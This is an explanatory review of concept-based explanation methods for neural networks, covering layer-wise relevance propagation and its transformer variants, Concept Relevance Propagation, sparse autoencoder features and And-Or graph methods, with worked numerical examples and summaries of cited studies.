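# Attributing model predictions to human-understandable concepts through relevance propagation and graph-based methods

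## What it means to explain a prediction by concepts

Concept-based explanation is a branch of explainable artificial intelligence, the field that studies why machine-learning models produce the outputs they do. It explains a prediction using concepts that a person can name, such as "fur", "beak" or the phrase "take it easy", rather than pixels or isolated words. One family of methods, relevance propagation, traces a neural network's score for its answer back to the internal components that produced it. A researcher then works out what those components detect. Another family, graph-based methods, describes the prediction as a diagram of parts or inputs joined by AND and OR.

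### A classifier and its score

A single photograph of a bird is enough to introduce the machinery. Achtibat, Dreyer and colleagues (2023), in *From Attribution Maps to Human-Understandable Explanations through Concept Relevance Propagation*, examined an image classifier that had labelled such a photograph "Northern Flicker", a North American woodpecker. The photograph enters the network as a grid of numbers, the brightness of each pixel in red, green and blue. These numbers then pass through a stack of layers, each made up of many small calculators called neurons. A neuron multiplies every number it receives by a weight, which training has fixed, and adds up the products and a constant. In many networks the sum then goes through the ReLU function (short for rectified linear unit), which keeps positive numbers and replaces negative ones with zero:

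a = max(0, w₁x₁ + w₂x₂ + … + wₙxₙ + b)

The result, a, is the neuron's activation. Suppose a neuron receives the inputs 2 and 1, with weights 0.5 and −3 and no constant. The sum is 1 − 3 = −2, so the activation is 0. If the second input drops to 0, the activation rises to 1. One input can therefore cancel another's effect, which is partly why it is hard to divide the credit for an output among its inputs.

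Image classifiers often use convolutional layers. In these layers, each filter, a small set of weights, slides across the image and computes an activation at every position. Its grid of activations is called a channel. If a filter responds to red patches, its channel has high values wherever the image is red. Here, "unit" means any internal component that gets its own score in an explanation, whether a neuron, a whole channel or one of the learned features described below.

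The network's last layer outputs a score for each class, such as "Northern Flicker" or "Bee Eater", and a final step turns these scores into probabilities. In practice, explaining a prediction means accounting for one such number, and researchers differ in which one they choose. For tasks with several classes, for example, Ren, Li and colleagues (2021), in *Defining and Quantifying the Emergence of Sparse Concepts in DNNs*, explain the log-odds of the correct class, log(p/(1−p)).

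### What a heatmap leaves out

The familiar way to explain an image classification is a heatmap, where each pixel's colour shows its importance to the score. Some heatmaps show an attribution, which divides the output among the inputs according to how much each contributed. Layer-wise relevance propagation (LRP) produces heatmaps of this kind by passing the score backward through the network, layer by layer. Others show gradients, which measure how fast the score would change if a pixel changed slightly, so a pixel can have a large attribution but a small gradient, or the reverse.

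For the Northern Flicker, the heatmap highlighted the bird's head, especially its black eye and red stripe. This shows where the important pixels were, but not whether the stripe's colour, its shape or both mattered, or how much the head counted compared with the feathers. Achtibat and colleagues also report that heatmaps for birds almost always highlight the head or upper body, whatever the species, so they do little to explain why the network chose one species over another. They give a starker example from a model that estimates people's ages, in which the heatmaps for a small child, a young adult and a person over sixty all highlight the eye region. By examining the units behind the three predictions, they linked the child's to large irides and round eyes, the young adult's to visible whites and eyebrows, and the oldest person's to features including wrinkles around the eyes.

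People do fill in what a heatmap omits, and they can get it wrong. In *Interpretability Beyond Feature Attribution*, Kim, Wattenberg and colleagues (2017) trained networks on pictures of zebras, cabs and cucumbers with a caption written into each picture, and varied how often the caption was wrong. They then tested the networks on pictures without captions to estimate whether each network relied on the object or the text. They showed heatmaps to 50 people and asked a simple question, how important the object and the caption had each been to the network. Participants answered correctly 52% of the time, where guessing would give 50%, and were very confident about as often when they were wrong as when they were right. The study used one artificial task and two gradient-based kinds of heatmap, so it doesn't show that heatmaps fail in general.

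Researchers who want more than a map therefore look inside the network. *Analyzing Visual Aircraft Representations with Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) states that a useful explanation should connect the model's behaviour to internal activations that a person can inspect, interpret and change.

### Two earlier attempts

*Network Dissection* (2017), one of two methods from that year that set the pattern for much later work, tested whether single channels correspond to things people have words for. Bau, Zhou and colleagues ran images with labelled regions for objects, parts, scenes, materials, textures and colours through a network and recorded where each channel's activations were in its top 0.5%. They then divided the area these places shared with a concept's labelled regions by the total area covered by either. A channel counted as a detector for "lamp" if this ratio exceeded 0.04, which is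 a low threshold. To test whether single channels were special, they blended the 256 channels of one layer into 256 random mixtures that preserved all the information in the layer. The mixtures matched 80% fewer distinct concepts, so the matches in that network did not arise merely from testing many directions. However, the method can find only concepts that someone has labelled, and a later critique, *Artificial Neural Nets and the Representation of Human Concepts* (2023), points out that only about a quarter of the labelled concepts matched any unit. More fundamentally, the critique objects that a match does not show whether removing the unit would change what the network does with that concept.

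Kim and colleagues instead started with a concept that the user supplies as a set of example images. To test whether stripes matter to the class "zebra", the user collects pictures of striped things and a set of random pictures. A simple classifier learns to separate the activations that the two sets produce in a chosen layer, and the direction that points from "random" towards "striped" is the concept activation vector. The method then takes a derivative to check whether moving each zebra picture's activations slightly in that direction would raise its zebra score. The final figure is the share of zebra pictures for which it would. Since any set of pictures yields some direction, even a meaningless one, Kim and colleagues repeated the training with different random pictures, typically 500 times, and kept only concepts with consistent results. The test measures how sensitive a whole class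 is to stripes, not the share of one prediction's score that stripes account for. Achtibat and colleagues criticize this whole line of work because somebody has to think of the concept before it can be tested.

### What an internal unit detects

Since then, the word "concept" has been used beyond that definition. *Concept-based Explainable Artificial Intelligence*, a survey by Poeta, Ciravegna and colleagues (2025), found it defined in very different ways and sorted the uses into four types: attributes that people define, clusters of similar samples, representative examples from the training data, and fragments of textual descriptions. For relevance propagation and And-Or graphs, it is more helpful to distinguish three meanings the word has in that work: what an internal unit detects, a named part of an object, and a combination of inputs that acts together.

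Achtibat and colleagues use "concept" to mean what a unit detects. Their method, Concept Relevance Propagation (CRP), follows only the relevance that flows through chosen channels, and they name a channel after looking at images in which it mattered a great deal. For example, they named channel 274 in one layer of the VGG-16 network "fur". For the woodpecker, they found channels they called "red spot", "black eyes" and "dots". The dotted texture, largely on the bird's torso, contributed most to the prediction, although a reader of the heatmap would probably have expected the head to matter most. They acknowledge that the names rest on their subjective reading of the example images.

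However, a unit may respond to several unrelated things. One proposed reason is superposition, the idea that a network may represent more concepts than it has neurons by storing each concept as a direction across many neurons. To separate these directions, researchers can train a second network, called a sparse autoencoder, on the activations of the first. Its encoder turns the activations into a usually much longer list of learned features, and its decoder approximates the original activations by adding up one fixed direction per feature, each multiplied by how active that feature is. Training penalises both the error in the rebuilt activations and the total activity of the features, so that only a few features are active for any one input. *Position* (2025), which argues for using these tools to discover unknown concepts, calls a feature interpretable when its values track the presence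 or absence of a single concept.

Templeton, Conerly and colleagues (2024), in *Scaling Monosemanticity*, trained three sparse autoencoders on activations from the middle of Anthropic's language model Claude 3 Sonnet. The largest had about 34 million features, of which fewer than 300 on average were active for a given token (a word or piece of a word). One feature responded to mentions of the Golden Gate Bridge and also to pictures of it, though the autoencoder was trained only on text. To check this label, the researchers had another model rate how well it fitted the text that activated the feature. They also changed the feature's activation to see whether the output changed accordingly, an intervention that Network Dissection did not offer. But they had chosen this feature and three others because they were easy to interpret. About 65% of the features in the largest autoencoder never became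 active in a sample of ten million tokens, and the reconstructed activations captured at least 65% of the variation in the originals, which may leave a good deal out. For image models, *Evaluating the Interpretability of Sparse Autoencoders with Concept Annotations* (Klotz, Dantas and colleagues, 2026) reports that one concept can be spread across several features, and that neither an autoencoder's design nor how well it reconstructs activations guarantees that its features match human concepts.

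### A named part of an object

Graph-based methods that explain object parts start with a part that a person has named. The person marks a horse's head, for example, in a few images, and the method looks for the units that help to locate it. The result is an And-Or graph, which has two kinds of branching node. In a graph of a bicycle, "bicycle" is an AND node because all its children (the frame, wheels and handlebars) must be present. The handlebars can be either straight or dropped, so "handlebars" is an OR node, which needs only one child. If the wheels also come in two sizes, the graph covers four different bicycles, and choosing one child at each OR node specifies one of them.

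Judea Pearl used AND-OR graphs for heuristic search before computer vision researchers adopted them. In *A Stochastic Grammar of Images*, Zhu and Mumford (2006) adapted them to describe what pictures contain, much as a grammar describes sentences. In their graphs, AND nodes break a thing into components, while OR nodes switch between alternatives, such as the front, side and back views of a car.

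Song-Chun Zhu later helped to carry the idea over to neural networks. In *Mining Interpretable AOG Representations from Convolutional Networks via Active Question Answering*, Zhang, Cao and colleagues (2018) build a four-layer graph for an object part. At the top, an OR node for "head" selects among appearances, such as a black sheep's head seen from the side. Each appearance is an AND node made up of smaller regions, such as an eye, or of surroundings, such as the neck. Each region is an OR node that selects the most strongly activated of several neighbouring units within one channel, because the position of an eye can vary slightly. These units form the bottom layer. A concept in this graph is something that a person pointed at, so its name is not in doubt in the way that "fur" is for channel 274. It is still uncertain whether the classifier relied on the head when it recognised the horse,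 because units can help to locate a head while contributing little to the final score.

### A combination of inputs that acts together

Ren and colleagues, whose group at Shanghai Jiao Tong University includes Quanshi Zhang, the first author of the horse-head work, use And-Or graphs to represent concepts defined without reference to units. In the sentence "sit down and take it easy", the words "take", "it" and "easy" jointly mean "calm down". This joint meaning adds an amount to the network's output that disappears if any of the three words is missing, so the words stand in an AND relation. Such an effect, beyond the effects of smaller groups of words, is an interaction, and the strongest interactions are the concepts. This use of "concept" does not fit comfortably into any of the four types in the survey by Poeta and colleagues. *Explaining Generalization Power of a DNN Using Interactive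 Concepts* (2023), which takes this approach, acknowledges that there is no universally accepted definition of a concept in a neural network, and no theory to ensure that interactions match the concepts people think with.

Most networks cannot accept an input with a missing part, so researchers usually simulate removing a word or pixel by masking it, which means replacing it with a baseline value. The baseline might be a black pixel, the average pixel or a placeholder word. If S is the set of inputs to keep, Ren and colleagues leave input i unchanged when i belongs to S and replace it with a baseline value rᵢ otherwise. *Explaining by Removing* (2020) describes 26 explanation methods as different ways of simulating the removal of inputs and summarising the effects.

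Blacking out part of an image, though, replaces it with a black square, which may never have appeared in the network's training data. Sridhar, Xue and Wong (2026), in *Missingness Bias Calibration in Feature Attribution Explanations*, show a brain scan that a classifier correctly labels "tumor". When they black out irrelevant regions, the label changes to "healthy" even though the tumour is still visible. An explanation computed from that masked scan would wrongly attribute evidence of a tumour to the blacked-out regions. Sridhar and colleagues reduce this distortion by fitting a simple correction to the classifier's outputs, without retraining the classifier.

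The choice of baseline also affects how researchers judge explanations. One common test replaces the pixels that a heatmap ranks highest with baseline values and measures how quickly the score falls. Picard, Boissin and colleagues (2024), in *Back to the Baseline*, ran this test on more than 15 attribution methods with over 2,000 images, and the ranking of the methods changed with the baseline. They proved that the problem arises even in a linear model, where zero and random-noise baselines make different methods optimal. None of the existing baselines they tried both removed the information and kept the images close to what the network normally receives. They propose a new baseline that better balances these two goals. Ren and colleagues call the best choice of baseline an open problem.

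### Where researchers disagree

Some apparent disagreements arise because researchers use the word "concept" for different things. A channel that responds to dots, a graph that locates the woodpecker's head and an interaction between two patches of the photograph could all correctly describe the same prediction, because each describes a different aspect of it. Four disputes remain even when the meaning of "concept" is clear.

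Relevance propagation needs rules for dividing a score among the inputs of every neuron, including inputs that cancel each other, and critics question whether those rules have a sound justification. For graph-based methods, Ren and colleagues proved that a graph containing every possible interaction reproduces the network's output on every masked version of an input. They take this as evidence that the graph is faithful to the network's reasoning. Others dispute this inference because two systems may produce the same outputs in different ways.

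When a unit is labeled only after it is found, as with "fur" and the bridge feature, example images may suggest a word that covers only part of what the unit responds to, or more than it responds to. The remaining dispute is whether explanations by concepts help the people they are meant for. With heatmaps, Kim and colleagues' 50 participants were barely better than chance at telling a picture from a caption. Finding out whether explanations by concepts do better requires experiments with people as well as with networks.

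## The case for tracing relevance backwards through the network

Layer-wise relevance propagation (LRP) divides a network's score among everything that contributed to it. Bach, Binder and colleagues introduced the method in *On Pixel-Wise Explanations for Non-Linear Classifier Decisions by Layer-Wise Relevance Propagation* (2015) to measure how much each pixel counts for or against a classification. They also applied it to an older kind of classifier, which counts small visual patterns. In one such classifier, trained to recognise aeroplanes, blue sky seemed to count as evidence for a plane, while the plane's tail consistently received negative relevance.

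### Dividing the score

Relevance starts at the output, where it equals the model's score for a class. Each unit divides its relevance among the units in the layer below that fed into it, and each lower unit adds up the shares it receives. If no unit keeps or creates any relevance, the total in every layer equals the score. Bach and colleagues made this property, called conservation, the defining constraint of the method. Relevance is positive when it is evidence for the class and negative when it is evidence against the class.

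Conservation does not specify how much each unit should get. The simplest answer is to divide relevance in proportion to contributions:

R(i from j) = (z_ij / z_j) · R_j

R_j is the relevance assigned to unit j, and R(i from j) is the part it passes to unit i in the layer below. The contribution z_ij is unit i's activation multiplied by the weight of its connection to unit j. The total z_j is the sum of all contributions to unit j, plus the unit's constant if it has one. A constant absorbs some relevance, so conservation is only approximate unless researchers count the constant as an extra input.

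*Interpreting the Predictions of Complex ML Models by Layer-wise Relevance Propagation* (2016) explains that a feature should count as relevant only if the classifier reacts to it and the image contains it. The rule therefore uses the activation as well as the weight. In a linear classifier, the gradient is just the weight, so it is the same for every image, whether or not the feature is present.

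### A network small enough to work by hand

Take a network with two inputs, x₁ = 2 and x₂ = 1, two hidden units and one output:

h₁ = ReLU(x₁ + 2x₂) = 4

h₂ = ReLU(2x₁ − x₂) = 3

y = 2h₁ − h₂ = 5

The output's relevance of 5 is the sum of contributions of 8 from h₁ and −3 from h₂, so the basic rule gives these hidden units relevances of 8 and −3. Each input contributed 2 to h₁, so each gets half of h₁'s relevance, which is 4. For h₂, x₁ contributed 4 and x₂ contributed −1, a total of 3. Therefore x₁ gets (4/3) × (−3) = −4 from h₂, and x₂ gets (−1/3) × (−3) = 1. In total, x₁ gets 4 − 4 = 0 and x₂ gets 4 + 1 = 5.

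Although x₁ is the larger input and feeds both hidden units, it gets nothing because its effects on the output through those units cancel. As long as both units are active, y = 2(x₁ + 2x₂) − (2x₁ − x₂) = 5x₂.

Another rule ignores negative contributions and divides relevance among the positive ones. The output then gives all 5 to h₁ and nothing to h₂, and h₁ passes 2.5 to each input. The earlier rule assigns x₁ no relevance, while this one assigns it as much as x₂. Both rules conserve the total of 5, so conservation alone is not enough to choose between them.

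Bach and colleagues acknowledged from the start that a decomposition can satisfy conservation without being unique or meaningful. Their example was a rule that divides relevance in proportion to the absolute size of each contribution. This rule satisfies conservation, but in the small network it would give h₂, which lowers the score, a relevance of about 1.4. They suggested adding further constraints, for example that a larger positive contribution should never receive less relevance than a smaller one. Both the basic rule and the positive-only rule meet that constraint as well.

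### What epsilon and gamma are for

The basic rule runs into trouble when large contributions nearly cancel. Suppose a unit with a relevance of 1 received contributions of 10 and −9.9. Their sum is 0.1, so the rule passes on relevances of 100 and −99. The epsilon rule adds a small number, ε, to the denominator (or subtracts it if z_j is negative):

R(i from j) = z_ij / (z_j ± ε) · R_j

With ε = 0.4, the same unit passes on 20 and −19.8, which add up to 0.2, so the stabiliser has absorbed 0.8 of the relevance. Samek, Arras and colleagues, in *Explaining the Decisions of Convolutional and Recurrent Neural Networks*, describe this loss as useful because it pushes the relevance of units with weak or contradictory contributions towards zero and leaves a sparser explanation.

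The gamma rule favours positive contributions without discarding the negative ones. For a unit with a positive sum, it is

R(i from j) = (z_ij + γ·z_ij⁺) / (z_j + γ·Σz⁺) · R_j

where z_ij⁺ equals z_ij if it is positive and zero otherwise, and Σz⁺ adds up all the positive contributions. At γ = 0 this is the basic rule, and as γ grows it approaches the positive-only rule. Here is what each rule does to the small network, with ε and γ both set to 1 to make the effects easy to see (Samek and colleagues used ε = 0.001 in one experiment):

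| Rule | h₁ | h₂ | x₁ | x₂ | Total at the inputs |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Basic | 8 | −3 | 0 | 5 | 5 |
| Epsilon (ε = 1) | 6.67 | −2.50 | 0.17 | 3.29 | 3.46 |
| Gamma (γ = 1) | 6.15 | −1.15 | 1.76 | 3.24 | 5 |
| Positive only | 5 | 0 | 2.5 | 2.5 | 5 |

Samek and colleagues recommend different rules for different layers. In an image classifier, they use epsilon near the output and gamma or the positive-only rule in the convolutional layers. They reason that after many convolutional layers it is hard to tell whether a single pixel helped or hurt, and more practical to assign relevance to a group of pixels. For an unfamiliar ReLU network, they suggest starting with the positive-only rule everywhere, because it has no setting to tune. This is hard to reconcile with their requirement that relevance should have a meaningful sign, since for a positive score that rule never shows any evidence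 against the prediction. They also derive most of the rules from deep Taylor decomposition, a theory that critics dispute.

A heatmap therefore depends on the rules as well as the network. Samek and colleagues see the choice of rules as an advantage when a task has an objective way to assess explanations, since researchers can then try several combinations and keep the best.

### Rules for transformers

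Transformers, the networks behind today's language models and many image models, multiply activations by one another as well as by fixed weights, which causes a problem that weighted sums do not. Rezaei Jafari, Eberle and colleagues (2025) point out in *RelP* that the basic rule for a linear layer amounts to multiplying each input by its gradient. In the small network, the gradients are 0 and 5, and multiplying them by the inputs 2 and 1 gives 0 and 5 again. If a unit instead multiplies a = 0.5 by v = 4 to get 2, the gradient for v is 0.5 and the gradient for a is 4. Gradient times input then gives each factor a relevance of 2, for a total of 4, which is twice the output.

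An attention layer lets each token draw information from others. It computes a value vector for every token, then gives each token a weighted average of these vectors. To find the weights, it compares the token's query vector with every token's key vector, and the softmax function turns the results into positive numbers that add up to 1. The output therefore depends on the input through both the values and the weights. The simplest way to handle this is to hold the attention weights constant, so that the weighted average behaves like an ordinary linear layer and all the relevance flows to the values. Ali and colleagues proposed this in 2022 as CP-LRP (conservative propagation). It restores conservation, but the queries and keys get no relevance, so the explanation leaves out why a token attended to one word and not another.

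Normalisation layers keep activations within a steady range by dividing them by a measure of their overall size, such as their standard deviation. Doubling all the activations therefore barely changes the result, so gradient times input sums to nearly zero. Achtibat, Hatefi and colleagues (2024) report in *AttnLRP* that 99% of the relevance is lost with commonly used settings. Holding the divisor constant prevents this, because each activation then keeps the relevance of its normalised version.

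The rule is even simpler for activation functions such as GELU. GELU multiplies its input by a number between 0 and 1 that depends on that input. Researchers hold this number constant and pass all the relevance back to the input, since the function has only one.

Many transformers also contain multiplicative gates, which multiply one activation by another to control how much of the first passes through. The half-rule gives each factor half of the product's relevance, so a and v in the example get 1 each. In code, researchers treat half of the product as a constant, which halves the gradient and avoids counting relevance twice.

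Relevance can be split between the two factors of a product in several ways and still be conserved. Samek and colleagues compare three such rules for LSTMs, older recurrent networks that use gates to control what information they keep. One splits relevance equally, another splits it in proportion to the two activations, and the third gives all of it to the signal passing through the gate and none to the gate itself. The third rule clearly outperformed the other two on standard LSTMs. Holding attention weights constant follows the same principle.

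### AttnLRP

Achtibat and colleagues, several of whom had introduced CRP the year before, handled attention in the opposite way. Their method, AttnLRP, splits relevance equally between the values and the attention weights. They justify the equal split with the Shapley value, a formula from game theory for dividing a joint gain. With zero as the baseline, removing either factor makes the product zero, so each factor receives half.

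The attention weights then have relevance to pass back through the softmax to the queries and keys. For this step the rule is

R_i = x_i · (R′_i − s_i · ΣR′_j)

where x_i is an input to the softmax, s_i is the matching output, R′_i is the relevance that has arrived at that output, and the sum covers all the outputs. Take two inputs, 1 and 0, which the softmax turns into 0.73 and 0.27. If a relevance of 1 arrives at the first output and none at the second, the first input gets 1 × (1 − 0.73) = 0.27 and the second gets 0. The remaining 0.73 disappears.

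This breaks strict conservation. When all its inputs are zero, a softmax still outputs equal positive numbers, so part of its output behaves like a constant that can't be attributed to any input. Achtibat and colleagues argue that this part should absorb relevance, just as the constant in a linear layer does. Earlier methods forced the relevance back onto the inputs, which can give relevance to an input that is zero. The next backward step then divides by a number close to zero. On a question about Mount Everest, two of these methods produced positive and negative relevances as large as 10¹⁵ in magnitude, and their heatmaps looked like random noise. With AttnLRP and CP-LRP, the values stayed between −4 and 4.

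To compare the methods, Achtibat and colleagues masked parts of the input from most to least relevant, then from least to most relevant, and measured the area between the two curves of the model's confidence. A larger area means a better ranking. When the language model LLaMA 2-7b predicted words from Wikipedia, AttnLRP scored 10.93 and CP-LRP 7.85. On film reviews, the scores were 2.50 and 1.72. For an image transformer, CP-LRP scored 2.53 with the epsilon rule and 6.06 with the gamma rule, while AttnLRP scored 6.19 with the gamma rule. Nearly all the improvement on images therefore came from the gamma rule rather than from tracing relevance through the attention weights. Picard and colleagues found that the baseline value used for masking can also change how methods rank in this test.

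Arras, Puri and colleagues (2025), in *A Close Look at Decomposition-based XAI-Methods for Transformer Language Models*, tested the methods without masking anything. They used about 29,000 natural sentences in which a model had to choose between a singular and a plural verb, and explained the difference between the scores of the two forms. They then checked how often the verb's subject was among the two most relevant tokens:

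| Model | Constant attention | AttnLRP |
|---|---|---|
| BERT-base | 69% | 78% |
| Llama-3.2-1B | 69% | 88% |
| GPT2-small | 74% | 71% |
| GPT2-XL | 82% | 78% |

On both GPT-2 models, a third method called ALTI-Logit, which also holds attention constant, beat both versions of LRP. Arras and colleagues could not explain why the ranking changed between models built from similar parts. Their test assumes that a model that picks the right verb has relied on the verb's subject. That is likely in general, but a nearby word can sometimes lead to the same answer.

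### Which rules researchers use now

Work from 2025 and 2026 has not settled on one set of rules. Rezaei Jafari and colleagues hold attention constant and use the half-rule for gates in relevance patching, a fast way of estimating the effect of interventions. *HiLRP* (2026), a method for vision transformers, also holds attention constant and applies the gamma rule to linear and convolutional layers, which fits the image results above. Its algorithm stops if it finds a normalisation step that would run without the modified rule. *Playing the network backward* (2026) lists another recent method, DAVE, that holds attention weights and normalisation statistics fixed.

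Others use AttnLRP. *Transformer Is Inherently a Causal Learner* (2026) applies a version with the epsilon rule to transformers that forecast time series. Allouche and Keshet (2026), in *Mitigating Multimodal LLMs Hallucinations via Relevance Propagation at Inference Time*, apply AttnLRP to models that answer questions about images and sound. They found that text received most of the relevance, and that this imbalance tended to be greatest when the model was wrong. They adjusted the model's keys and values as it answered to shift relevance towards the image. On a test of whether the model can tell if particular objects appear in a picture, this raised the average accuracy of LLaVA-1.5-7B from 79.8% to 87.9%. The gain shows that relevance is useful for steering a model, but it could be useful for this even if it divides the credit incorrectly.

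The software has become simpler too. Arras and colleagues proved that researchers can compute both LRP and AttnLRP by marking certain quantities as constants and then running the ordinary gradient calculation. AttnLRP ran 1.5 to 2 times as fast this way as with the original toolbox. *Always Keep Your Promises* (2025) instead applies LRP rules to the graph of operations that deep-learning software already records for computing gradients, so the method does not have to be rebuilt for every architecture.

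### Why its developers prefer it

Speed is the most practical reason. LRP needs one forward pass to compute the prediction and one backward pass to divide it among the inputs, however long the input is. Masking tokens one at a time takes a forward pass for each token, so a 1,000-word prompt needs at least 1,000 passes. Samek and colleagues say fast implementations can produce hundreds of explanations per second.

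LRP's developers also say that it is less noisy than gradients. In a deep network, the gradient can change sharply between nearly identical inputs, a problem called gradient shattering, which makes heatmaps speckled. LRP's basic rule is just gradient times input, so the improvement comes from its other rules rather than from working backwards in itself. In the masking test on the image transformer, gradient times input scored only 0.80, well below CP-LRP with either epsilon or gamma. Achtibat and colleagues saw no visible noise in language models, so they used the epsilon rule there.

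Samek and colleagues saw a similar difference in a network that answers questions about pictures of simple 3D objects. For questions about whether two objects had the same shape, "shape" was the word that most often ranked among LRP's top three. For gradient times input, the top words were "object", "the" and "thing". LRP's result makes more sense to a person, although that does not prove the network relied on the word "shape".

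LRP's main advantage for explaining predictions by concepts is that it scores every internal unit as it traces relevance backwards. Achtibat and colleagues used these scores to study how the language model Phi-1.5 completed "The ice bear lives in the" with "Arctic". Among the most relevant units was neuron 3948 in layer 17, which responded to sentences about cold. When they switched it off and strongly amplified a neuron associated with sweets, the model placed ice bears in a candy store. Because they made both changes at once, the result does not show how much "Arctic" had depended on the cold neuron alone. LXT's *Layer-wise Relevance Propagation eXplains Transformers*, the documentation for the group's software, recommends the same approach for labelling the learned features of sparse autoencoders. CRP, the earlier method by Achtibat and colleagues, also starts from scores for single channels.

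## From relevant units to concepts a person can name

LRP gives every channel in an image classifier a relevance score, but knowing that channel 187 mattered is of little use to a person who doesn't know what it detects. CRP also draws a separate heatmap for each important channel and finds example images that a person can use to name the channel.

### Following relevance through one channel

Achtibat and colleagues begin with an ordinary LRP pass from the score of one class. In a convolutional layer, they sum the relevance across all positions in each channel and rank the channels by the total. For each of the top few channels, they repeat the backward pass but set the relevance of every other channel in that layer to zero. The remaining relevance is propagated to the pixels by the usual rules and forms a heatmap for that channel alone.

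The masked form of the propagation formula is

R(i from j | θ) = (z_ij / z_j) · m_j · R_j

Here θ lists the class to explain and the units through which relevance may flow. The mask m_j is 1 if θ lists unit j or lists no units in that layer, and 0 otherwise. R_j is the relevance that reached unit j under the conditions set in higher layers. Channels listed in the same layer combine like OR, because relevance can pass through any of them, while channels listed in different layers combine like AND, because relevance must pass through a listed channel in each layer.

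LRP already uses such a mask at the output. To explain "dog", it starts with the score for "dog" and sets the scores for all other classes to zero. CRP also applies masks inside the network, so a researcher can condition an explanation on both "dog" and "fur".

The last step is to add up the values in the channel's heatmap. If the rules conserve relevance, the total equals the relevance the channel had at the start, which is its contribution to the score. A rule that absorbs relevance, such as the epsilon rule, makes the total smaller.

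In the small network from the previous section, following each hidden unit separately with the basic rule gives:

| Path | x₁ | x₂ | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Through h₁ | 4 | 4 | 8 |
| Through h₂ | −4 | 1 | −3 |
| Both (ordinary LRP) | 0 | 5 | 5 |

The first input's total was zero because its two opposite contributions cancelled out. An ordinary heatmap doesn't show that a small change to x₁ would change both hidden units while leaving the output at 5.

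Image heatmaps can also obscure which concept contributed most. In one photograph of a dog, Achtibat and colleagues found that the "fur" channel contributed more to the score than the "eye" channel, although the ordinary heatmap was most intense at the eye. The relevance of "fur" was spread over a large area, so each pixel received little. The relevance of "eye" fell on a few pixels, where a "snout" channel added more.

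A channel's heatmap can also start from the channel's own activation instead of a class score, which shows where the channel detected its pattern regardless of how that pattern affected the class score. *Localizing predictive concepts encoded in neural representations via hierarchical testing* (2026) treats each filter as one concept and uses both kinds of heatmap for a convolutional network that takes DNA as input and has an output for each cell type. Starting from a cell type's output shows which DNA bases contributed to that output through a given filter, while starting from the filter shows which bases it responds to in general.

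### Choosing the example images

Researchers usually find out what a channel detects by looking at the images that activate it most. Achtibat and colleagues object that a network may not use a strong activation. Suppose a later unit computes max(0, a − b) from two features. In one image, a = 10 and b = 12, so the unit outputs 0 and neither feature contributes anything through it. In another, a = 3 and b = 1, so the unit outputs 2. If the unit receives a relevance of 2, the basic rule assigns relevance 3 to a and −1 to b. Choosing by activation would pick the first image to illustrate a, even though a contributed nothing through this unit in that image.

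Their alternative, Relevance Maximization, picks the second. It runs LRP on every image in a dataset, records how relevant the channel was to the chosen class, and keeps the images with the highest values, often the top eight. This ranking uses what *Normalized Relevance Measure as a Unifying Framework to Explain Neural Network Latent Structures* (2026) calls joint relevance, which measures how much a unit matters to an output on a given image. A heatmap shows what the paper calls conditional relevance, which measures how much each input matters once the unit and the output are fixed.

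The two ways of choosing examples can suggest different names. For channel 350 in one layer of VGG-16, the strongest activations came from brightly coloured cars, bananas and artichokes. The classes for which it was most relevant were "alligator", "limousine" and "crocodile", and the images chosen by relevance were mostly grey. The channel ranked second in its layer for the top alligator picture, with 5.1% of the total absolute relevance, but 27th for the ambulance picture that activated it most, with 0.8%. The network seems to use the channel's response to coarse texture to recognise reptile scales rather than fruit and vegetables.

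That conclusion still depends on LRP having divided the relevance correctly. The first layer of a bird classifier allows a better check, because its filters' weights apply directly to red, green and blue. Two filters activated strongly on green, but Relevance Maximization linked one of them, channel 55, to yellow. The weights are consistent with this, since both filters favour green, but channel 55 suppresses blue, the opposite of yellow, while the other suppresses red. In deeper layers, a filter's purpose is harder to read from its weights.

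Relevance Maximization is also less sensitive than activation-based selection to how images are scored. A channel has a value at every position in the image, so researchers must choose, somewhat arbitrarily, whether to rank images by the sum of those values or by the largest one. For one VGG-16 channel, both relevance rankings and the summed activations produced maritime scenes, while the largest activations produced mostly dogs' legs. For another, both relevance rankings and the largest activations produced bow ties and neckties, while the summed activations produced round shapes and orange objects. Across the network's convolutional layers, the two relevance rankings generally shared more images than the two activation rankings did, although this agreement doesn't show that the images represent a channel's concept correctly.

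Relevance Maximization shows only what a channel is useful for on a particular dataset, and may miss other things the channel responds to. Achtibat and colleagues suggest looking at both the examples with the highest relevance and those with the highest activation.

Even a well-chosen photograph contains many things besides the concept. The researchers therefore crop each example to the region that can affect the channel's most active or relevant position, then black out the parts where the channel's heatmap falls below a threshold, such as 40% of its maximum. One set of examples included a bird with a striking red dot on its head and a drill giving off a blue spark, details that the researchers admit distracted them. Cropping and masking left the stripes on the bird's breast and the hair-like sparks beside the drill.

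Sorting the examples by class can also help. One channel's examples showed such a mixture of objects that the common element was hard to see. Grouping them under the three classes that used the channel most made it easier to see that the common element was the color red, which appeared in the berries for "strawberry", the stripes for "ambulance" and the flesh on the head for "hen".

Most of the computing happens once per network. With a version of VGG-16 and 50,000 images, finding the examples for all 13 convolutional layers took 21 to 27 minutes on a single graphics card, depending on the card, and preparing the masks took another 28 to 50 minutes. After that, ranking the channels for a new prediction and drawing heatmaps for the top few took less than a second.

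### Maps and graphs of concepts

A concept atlas combines the channel heatmaps into one picture. Achtibat and colleagues divide the image into patches of similar neighbouring pixels and add up each channel's relevance within each patch. They colour each patch by its most relevant channel and overlay dots in the colour of the second most relevant.

For the Northern Flicker, the channels named "red spot" and "black eyes" were the most relevant at the head, and two "dots" channels covered most of the upper body. "Red spot" also ranked second in part of the tail, where the feathers have a red stripe. An ordinary heatmap can show that the tail mattered, but not that the same channel responded to red there and on the head.

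An atlas can also show that an expected concept is missing. When VGG-16 labelled a photograph of a man standing in water "swimming trunks", the five most relevant channels in the examined layer covered his upper body, skin and hair, and the water, but none seemed to concern the trunks. Fraunhofer HHI, the Berlin institute where CRP was developed, describes similar findings from models that locate or outline objects. In those models, CRP revealed concepts that focus on the background instead of the object.

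The leading channels may account for only a small part of the score, though. For a picture of a tabby cat, the most relevant of the 512 channels in one layer had 5.8% of the total relevance, so the top five together had at most 29%. An explanation that names five concepts can therefore leave out most of what contributed to the score, even if it is correct about each concept.

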